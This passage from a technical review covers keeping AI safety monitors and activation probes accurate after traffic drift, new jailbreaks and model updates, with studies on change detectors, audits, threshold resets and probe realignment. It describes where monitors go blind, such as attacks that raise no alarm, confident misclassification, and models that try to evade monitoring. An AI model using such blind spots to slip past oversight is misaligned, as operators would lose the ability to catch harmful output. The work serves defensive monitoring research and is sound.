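Sandoval and Topcu tested detection on ten categories of harm that the probes had not trained on, with ten runs for each. Each run began with 2,000 normal items. The share of traffic from the new category (the attack rate) then rose steadily from 0 to 0.30 over 19,000 items. They compared RCV with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the classifier's scores.

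| | RCV's CUSUM | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Median attack rate at the alarm | 0.115 | 0.134 |
| Items since the attack began (calculated) | About 7,300 | About 8,500 |
| Attack items among them (calculated) | About 420 | About 570 |
| False alarms on clean streams | 14 of 90 | 0 of 90 |

The two calculated rows are not in the paper. They follow from the steady rise in the attack rate, which reaches 0.115 after 0.115/0.30 × 19,000 items and averages half of 0.115 until then.

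RCV's lead of about 1,200 items would be roughly three hours at the hypothetical service. But the comparison doesn't show which signal is better. Both detectors had the same nominal limit on false alarms, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised none, so a lower threshold might have made it as fast as RCV.

RCV's false alarms would be a burden at this volume. If each clean stream ran for 19,000 items, 14 alarms in 90 streams imply an average run length of about 112,000 items, or one false alarm every 11 days. The estimate is rough because the 90 streams were variations on one stream, not independent samples.

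A third detector, which counted low-confidence verdicts, raised a false alarm on all 90 clean streams. Such verdicts made up 6.1% of its reference traffic and 7.3% of the later clean traffic, a larger difference than its threshold allowed.

### The audit and the acceptance test

After an alarm, RCV follows these steps:

1. Label 300 recent items and use them to refit and recalibrate the probes.
2. Test the new probes on 300 other labelled items.
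3. Accept them if recall is no more than five percentage points below its level before the attack, and the share of safe items blocked is no more than five points above.
4. If they fail, label another 300 items and try again, up to four attempts in all.
5. If the fourth attempt fails, fine-tune the classifier.

A repair that succeeds on the first attempt therefore takes 600 labels, and one that fails on every attempt takes 1,500. At 100 audits a day, collecting those labels takes 6 to 15 days, far longer than the three hours gained by the earlier alarm. An operator who wants a fast repair needs extra reviewers on call or a trusted model to do the labelling.

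The acceptance test is imprecise because few of its 300 items are harmful. In one example, 47 were harmful, so each miss lowered recall by about two points. Suppose recall before the attack was 81% and the minimum to pass is therefore 76%. A new system whose true recall is still 81% has about a 17% chance of failing, and one whose true recall has dropped to 71% has about a 25% chance of passing. The operator could improve the test by adding harmful examples from earlier audits and reported jailbreaks, which need no further labeling.

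### What the repairs achieved

The repair experiment covered 100 episodes, again with ten categories and ten runs each. New probes passed the test in 79 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600.

Accepted repairs usually improved recall slightly or not at all. Compared with the old probes, recall rose in 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8, with a median gain of 1.4 percentage points. In the successful episodes, the old probes already had a median recall of 79.2%. The paper gives the required minimum recall for only one run, where it was 76.1%, so many of the old probes would probably have passed too.

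This result supports only a weak version of the premise that updating a monitor after an alarm repairs it. The updated monitor met the standard in most episodes, but the old one had often degraded only slightly. It would make sense to test the current monitor on the 300 acceptance items first and update it only if it fails. With a false alarm every 11 days and 600 labels per alarm, the service would use about 19,500 labels a year on false alarms, and testing first could save up to half of them.

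Adding more labels to an audit had limited benefit. When Sandoval and Topcu let each audit grow until the data ran out, 87 of the 100 episodes passed. These included 11 of the 21 that had failed earlier, but five of those 11 passed on a different sample with no more labels than the original budget allowed. In the 13 episodes that never passed, the median change in recall between the first 300 labels and the last was zero.

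### The fine-tuning test

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier, Llama-Guard-3, for one of those 13 episodes, an attack with disinformation. Thirteen audits had used 3,720 labels without improving recall. The fine-tuning used 480 of those labels and took about six minutes on one graphics processor. They repeated it with five random seeds.

The table gives the results on a larger test of 2,820 items. To pass, a system had to have a recall of at least 76.1% and block at most 6.9% of safe items.

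| System | Recall | Safe items blocked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.4% | 4.7% | Pass |
| Original classifier with refitted probes | 78.4% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 80.3% to 85.2% | 6.5% to 8.5% | Fail with four of five seeds |
| Fine-tuned classifier with refitted probes | 79.2% | 3.3% | Pass with all five seeds |

Fine-tuning alone caught more harm but blocked too many safe items, which refitting the probes corrected. But the original classifier also passed with refitted probes. It failed the smaller test because that test had so few harmful items, and Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that the experiment does not show fine-tuning was necessary. When both classifiers had refitted probes, fine-tuning added less than one point of recall.

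The repair experiment used one classifier and simulated attacks. Each attack added a category from the dataset at a steadily rising rate, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. The experiment also didn't include a fixed schedule for comparison, so it cannot show whether waiting for an alarm would give a better monitor than refitting the probes every week with the same 600 labels.

### Resetting the reference

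After a successful repair, Sandoval and Topcu add the attack to the detector's reference traffic at the rate it had reached when the alarm went off. They then start the next attack from a different category.

They ran five such sequences, which had four, three, three, two and zero successful repairs. Three sequences ended with a failed repair, and the other two ended with an attack that raised no alarm (fraud in one, material harm in the other). The detector had caught both categories in every run where they were the first attack. By the time it missed fraud, attacks from earlier categories made up 54% of its reference traffic.

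The experiment changed the probes and the reference together, so it can't show which change stopped the detector from raising alarms. An outdated reference could have this effect on its own. Suppose the reference includes an attack at 11.5% of traffic. If that attack ends and another replaces it at 10%, the number of doubtful verdicts may never rise above the reference level. An operator should measure the reference again when an attack ends.

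*What Changed?* notes that a false-alarm guarantee applies only until the next reset, so a lifetime limit on the risk of a false alarm has to be divided among the periods between resets. One option is to give the r-th period a share proportional to 1/r². With a lifetime limit of 5%, the first period gets about 3.0%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%, so later alarms would need much stronger evidence. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms can instead keep the same average run length after every reset.

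Very frequent repairs can weaken the signal too. Minato and colleagues found that gradual learning inside the trees of a continuously updated forest caused 98.6% of the loss of the error signal that their detector needed. They recommend holding back such updates until an alarm, but a forest that did not adapt was up to 24 percentage points less accurate after a complete change. A monitor's operator could avoid this tradeoff by updating the live monitor and running the detector on a frozen copy. The copy's errors would show that traffic had changed, and an audit could then check whether the live monitor had adapted.

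### Standards that slip

After each repair, RCV also resets its acceptance standard for the next one to the recall measured in the test. If the first standard is 81% and each repair passes with the lowest permitted recall, four repairs could reduce recall to 61% without failing a test. A lucky result can also set a standard that the next repair may not reach.

Medical statisticians call the gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a developer whose proposed updates each lost 2.5 points of sensitivity (recall) or specificity (the share of negatives correctly identified) and gained half as much in the other. The approval test compared each update only with the last approved version and allowed a loss of five points. After about nine updates, both measures had fallen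 from about 79% to 72%.

Comparing each update with every version approved so far kept both measures at about 78%. Comparing each update only with the original version also worked in this case, but it failed when the early updates were real improvements, because later updates could then lose most of those gains and still pass.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that statistical guarantees against this decline generally assume unchanging data, an assumption a safety monitor's operator can't make. A practical safeguard is to keep a permanent set of labelled examples, add each new attack to it, and require a minimum recall on every part of the set. Measuring mistaken flags still requires recent traffic.

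### Training on old and new traffic

Sadeghian and colleagues retrain only on items that arrived after the estimated start of a change. This keeps out old examples whose labels may now be wrong, but it leaves less data to train on. Allowing a longer training window improved results on one group of streams and made them much worse on another, where the data changed more often.

For a safety monitor, the choice depends on what changed. After a policy revision, old examples with outdated labels would teach the monitor the wrong rule, so the operator has to relabel or remove them. After a new jailbreak, the old labels are still correct and the monitor still needs those examples to catch older attacks, but there are too few examples of the new attack. In RCV's detection test, only about 420 of the 7,300 items before the median alarm came from the attack. A random audit of 300 items at that point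 would contain about 35 attack items, and an audit during the silent jailbreak would contain one or two.

The operator should keep old and new traffic separate when measuring how much accuracy has fallen. Alarms come late, so the items just before an alarm already include some of the new attack. Counting them as old traffic makes the drop look smaller than it is. To reduce this error, Sadeghian and colleagues leave a gap of 200 items before the estimated start of the change. Removing the gap made results worse on the group of four streams where the difference was clear.

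The security company Sangfor generates training examples to make up for the shortage of new ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates a misuse classifier that protects its customers' chatbots. Staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless requests that share the threat's style or subject. Without the harmless requests, the classifier might learn to flag every request written in classical Chinese, the style of one of the jailbreaks.

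The system keeps every item that the current classifier gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some easy ones. For a new category of gambling requests, training on the difficult items alone gave a false positive rate of 8.8%, compared with 1.5% when the training data included some easy ones. An operator who retrained only on the misses from an audit could cause a similar rise in false positives.

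Each update starts again from the original base model and uses the training items kept from all earlier rounds, so a bad update does not carry over into the next one. The new classifier must reach an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, of at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat before it is deployed. It must also lose no more than five points on any earlier threat. That limit compares it only with the previous version, so scores could fall gradually over many rounds, but they barely fell in six. The score on classical Chinese jailbreaks was 96.7 after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth.

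In two months, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. These results are the best evidence here that an update can repair a safety monitor in service, but they depend on people confirming each threat. A statistical alarm without examples of the attack would not be enough to start the process.

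Ming and colleagues also tested a more automatic alternative, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which detects unusual prompts and then retrains a small part of the classifier's parameters to limit forgetting. It adapted to the jailbreaks but not to two kinds of misinformation, because those requests looked like ordinary text and the detector never flagged them to trigger an update.

### Testing a new monitor on live traffic

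An update that passes tests on stored examples may still do badly on live traffic. Sadeghian and colleagues therefore use a canary test, which gives a new model part of the live traffic before it fully replaces the old one. The new model handles 20% of items until 300 of them have labels, then all items until another 600 have labels. If it does worse than the old model by more than a set margin, they switch back. At 100 audits a day, collecting these 900 labels would take at least nine days.

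The canary test did more harm than good in most of the experiments. When one retraining was weighted the same as one wrong prediction, removing the test improved the overall result on 11 of 13 streams. The test had rejected many helpful updates and delayed others. It may be more worthwhile for a safety monitor, because a bad update could make the monitor let through dangerous requests or block thousands of harmless ones.

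An operator can get much of the protection without the exposure by running the new monitor in the background. Reviewers then need to label only the items on which the two monitors disagree, since the others can't show which is better. Sadeghian and colleagues use such disagreements for their final decision. If the new model is right on a of them and the old one on b, they require

(a − b) / √(a + b) ≥ 1

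If the monitors disagreed on 0.5% of the hypothetical service's traffic, reviewers could check all 50 disagreements in a day, and the new monitor would need to be right on at least 29. This threshold is lenient, since a new monitor that was only as good as the old one would pass by chance about one time in six. Collecting disagreements for a week would allow a stricter threshold. The comparison would still not reveal attacks that both monitors miss.

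## Monitors that read a model which is itself updated

In the cases so far, the traffic or the rules changed while the monitored model stayed the same. A monitor can also fail as soon as a developer replaces that model, and probes are the most at risk. A classifier that uses embeddings from another model faces the same risk when that model is updated.

The developer chooses when to update the model, so nobody needs a change detector to learn about it. Like a policy revision, a release should trigger a check directly, and the check can be run before the release. The operator runs stored, labelled prompts through the old and new versions and compares the monitor's errors. With 500 harmful prompts, the operator can measure a recall of about 90% to within three percentage points. A detector that tracks live traffic can't start collecting evidence until the new model is in service, and in the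 audit example it then needed almost three days.

### Updates that nobody announces

This argument assumes that the operator hears about the update, but operators who rent a model may not. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 endpoints (each one provider's service for a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or about 0.9 a year per endpoint, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They could not confirm the changes. When they asked about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

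A later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

A change detector is useful here, and changes in the model are easier to detect than changes in traffic. The first study repeatedly sent the same one-letter prompt, "x", and recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Because the prompt never changes, a new language or a burst of misuse in the traffic cannot set off an alarm, and a lasting change has to come from the model or the systems that run it. In tests on open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. Only 23%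 of responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities, but the later method needs only the output tokens.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible alternative to their test. An alarm from either method shows only that something about the service has changed, so it should trigger the same check as an announced release. Operators of probes will seldom need this detector, because a probe requires access to activations, and someone with that access usually runs the model and knows when it changes. The risk of missing a change is greater for monitors that read a rented model's text or use rented embeddings.

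### How often frozen probes fail

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often updating a model damages a probe. Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks. Three tasks were recognising harmful requests, personal information and high-stakes situations. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, was telling unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Duan then froze the probes, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the probes on the same held-out prompts. The tests covered six layers of each model and five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 test cells.

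Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The other seven involved fine-tuning. Three used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Another three merged those add-ons into the weights, and one used QLoRA, which trains an add-on for a quantised model.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive item (such as a harmful request) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Duan defined a "big drop" as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and considered a probe unusable if its AUC ended below 0.70.

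| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Big drops were also more common on some tasks than others. Across all updates, they occurred in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance.

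These percentages are less precise than the number of cells suggests, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs and merging an add-on hardly changed which probes failed. The ranking of tasks is also doubtful. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) followed Duan's set-up and used the same dataset for refusal-compliance. After fine-tuning on refusals, ordinary probes lost on average 0.05 to 0.08 of AUC on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. These losses roughly match or exceed Duan's big drops, on the task that Duan found most stable.

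### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

AUC does not depend on the monitor's threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same but more harmless items cross the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested for this on 16 public model updates, two of them also on a second dataset. They froze each probe with a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. In 10 of the 18 tests, the false positive rate at least doubled after the update, and in one it fell by at least half. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so Duan's criteria would not have identified any of these failures.

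At the hypothetical service, a fifteenfold rise would increase mistaken flags from 50 to about 740 a day. The earlier CUSUM for the flag rate, with a threshold of 4, would raise an alarm after about 90 items. A probe that starts to flag too few items is harder to notice, because flags also fall when attackers leave.

The stable AUC contrasts with Duan's fine-tuning results. One possible reason is that Shire and Kim reported the AUC for one selected layer per probe, while Duan's percentages cover all six layers, including some that an operator might not have chosen.

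Shire and Kim also compared checks that need no new labels. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the scores of stored harmless prompts detected most of the damaging updates, but it raised an alarm on 46% of the updates that did no damage. Those updates had shifted the scores but had little effect on how many crossed the threshold. A better check estimated the new false positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the same scores. It caught 92% of the damaged cells and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones. A rule based on AUC caught only 2% of the damaged cells.

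An operator could also count how many stored harmless prompts the monitor now flags. This requires a large sample, because at a 1% false positive rate the monitor would flag only about ten of 1,000 prompts, give or take three.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Duan also tried to predict the loss of AUC before testing the updated model. The inputs were the kind of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and the geometry of the old activations, such as how far apart the two classes were. Duan trained standard methods such as random forests on some of the cells and used them to rank the others by expected loss. Duan compared these methods with lookup tables, whose prediction for a cell is the average loss of similar cells.

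In the hardest test, the predictors ranked updates from a family absent from their training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table. For an unseen model, the advantage was much smaller (0.67 compared with 0.64), so the method is less useful to an operator whose model is not one of the two that Duan used.

When only 30% of the cells could be checked, choosing them by the predicted ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler methods did. An organisation with hundreds of probes could use this ranking to decide which to check first. An operator with one or two probes should test them all, which only requires running the stored prompts through the new model.

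### Realigning the activations

A probe can fail after fine-tuning even though the model still contains the information the probe needs. Duan trained new probes on activations from the updated models, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Fine-tuning had mostly moved the information to a different direction in the activations, so the old probe no longer detected it.

This makes a repair without labels possible:

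1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and record both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map, A, that converts each new activation into a close match for the old one.
3. Apply A to the activations of each live item before passing them to the old probe.

If φ′(x) is the new model's activation for item x and h is the old probe, the monitor's score becomes h(Aφ′(x)).

Duan tested this on 216 cells. In 105 of them, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but typical results exceeded it. For personal information, the best realignments brought the median AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The probes did much worse when Duan shuffled the pairs so that the map matched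 activations from different prompts, which shows that the gains depended on correct pairing.

Realignment does not reliably restore the threshold's target false positive rate. Shire and Kim tested two kinds of realignment map in 27 cases. The false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 with a Procrustes map, which is restricted to operations such as rotation.

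Resetting the threshold worked better. The operator scores stored harmless prompts with the new model and chooses the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine cells of Shire and Kim's first phase, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

The stored prompts must resemble the traffic. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026), a threshold set to flag 5% of one kind of harmless prompt flagged about 30% of another. Measuring misses still requires labelled harmful prompts, which the operator may already have from the monitor's training or earlier audits.

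### Whether to retrain after an update

These results weaken the case for automatically retraining a monitor whenever the model it reads is updated. Almost half of the probes in Duan's repair test needed no repair, and some in Shire and Kim's test may have needed only a new threshold. The operator should first measure the monitor's errors, then reset the threshold if the scores still rank items well. Only a probe that ranks items poorly needs to be realigned or refitted, and its threshold should then be reset.

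Refitting a misuse probe is also easier after a model update than after a new jailbreak. A harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, so the old labels are still correct. The operator can run the stored prompts through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting activations without new labels. Alpman and Altun describe this as inexpensive and usually preferable when the labelled texts are still available. Realignment suits operators who had to delete those texts, or whose supplier cannot share them. It requires activations from the old model, so the operator needs to record some before retiring that model.

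Oversight classifiers are harder to carry over, because the correct label can depend on what the model does. Alpman and Altun moved probes between different models using 600 unlabelled sentences. On their main tasks, which were about the content of a prompt, the best-transferring probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing. On a sycophancy task, where the label was whether the model changed its answer to agree with the user, AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe and from 0.78 to 0.71 for another. This was partly because the models gave in to the user on different prompts.

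A new model may therefore require new examples of its own behaviour. An operator could replay an old agent's false report through the new model, much as Zhang and colleagues did to train their probe, but this would not show when or how the new agent makes false reports. The sycophancy test was small, with 32 claims and four models. An ordinary version update may also do less damage than a move to a different model.

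Another option is to build probes that depend less on the exact activations. Bakker and Louizos describe each item by its angular distances from a fixed set of example prompts and train the probe on those distances. When they combined several layers in this way, fine-tuning reduced AUC on Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.03 to 0.04. These probes still need checking when the model changes. One that predicted whether a model's mathematical answer would be correct had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to guessing, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79.

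### When confidence stays high

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that operators must retrain safety classifiers at every model update. They trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings from Qwen models, then added artificial drift to the embeddings. AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, but the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its mistakes with confidence above 0.8.

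The mathematics of a linear classifier explains this. For an embedding z, the classifier computes a score w·z + b. The sign of the score determines the verdict, and its distance from zero determines the confidence. If the embedding drifts by ε, the score changes by w·ε. If that moves a score from 3 to −3, the verdict reverses, but the confidence is 95% before and after.

A detector that tracks only confidence can therefore miss a complete loss of accuracy. In this experiment, a sensitive detector could have caught the drop in confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and because confidence in a yes/no verdict is always between 0.5 and 1, that fall is at least half a standard deviation. By the formula ln γ / I, a CUSUM with one false alarm per 10,000 items would need at most about 70 items to detect it. But a detector set to ignore modest changes would miss it, and an alarm would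 not show whether the classifier had broken or the day's comments were harder. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that finding such failures requires labelled data at each model update.

Their drift was simulated, and they caution that real updates may have different effects. The drift was also much larger than they state. They equate a drift of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1°, but their formula for random drift adds noise of that size to each of 896 coordinates. The noise totals 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6 of the embedding's length, which turns the embedding by about 31°.

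They also report a similar collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because the change should shift all scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged. The experiment shows why high confidence does not prove accuracy, but it is weak evidence of how often model updates break a classifier. Duan's fine-tuned models and the public updates that Shire and Kim tested are better evidence of that.

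### New tools and tasks without new weights

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, for example when an agent gets new tools, users give it longer jobs, or someone edits its standing instructions. Faults in the systems that run a model can also change its behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

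Some of these changes have a known date. An operator who adds a tool can test the monitor on transcripts that use the tool before releasing it. Other changes have no clear date, as when users connect their own tools or gradually move from short questions to long projects. An alarm is useful in these cases. The operator could track conversation length, the mix of tools, or the monitor's embeddings, and respond to an alarm with an audit.

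Some evidence suggests that such changes can harm a monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a problem with long inputs. Alpman and Altun also found that, even without a change of model, probes trained on short prompts had an AUC of only 0.77 on documents of about 4,000 tokens with hidden instructions. Bakker and Louizos tested probes that predict whether a model's own mathematical answer will be correct. With the model unchanged, ordinary probes had an AUC of 0.78 on problems like those in their training data and 0.63 on a different collection. This task is closer to oversight because the label depends on the model's own work, though it involves detecting wrong answers rather than lies or hidden side tasks.

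There is very little direct evidence for oversight classifiers, and none of these studies ran a change detector on one while an agent's tools or tasks changed. Duan's four main tasks all concern the user's prompt. In a small additional test of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.08 of AUC after an update, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.03. Alfano and colleagues describe it as an open question whether even a misuse probe would transfer to other deployed systems or withstand models that try to evade monitoring. An operator who gives an agent new tools should therefore label some of the resulting transcripts, whether or not an alarm goes off.
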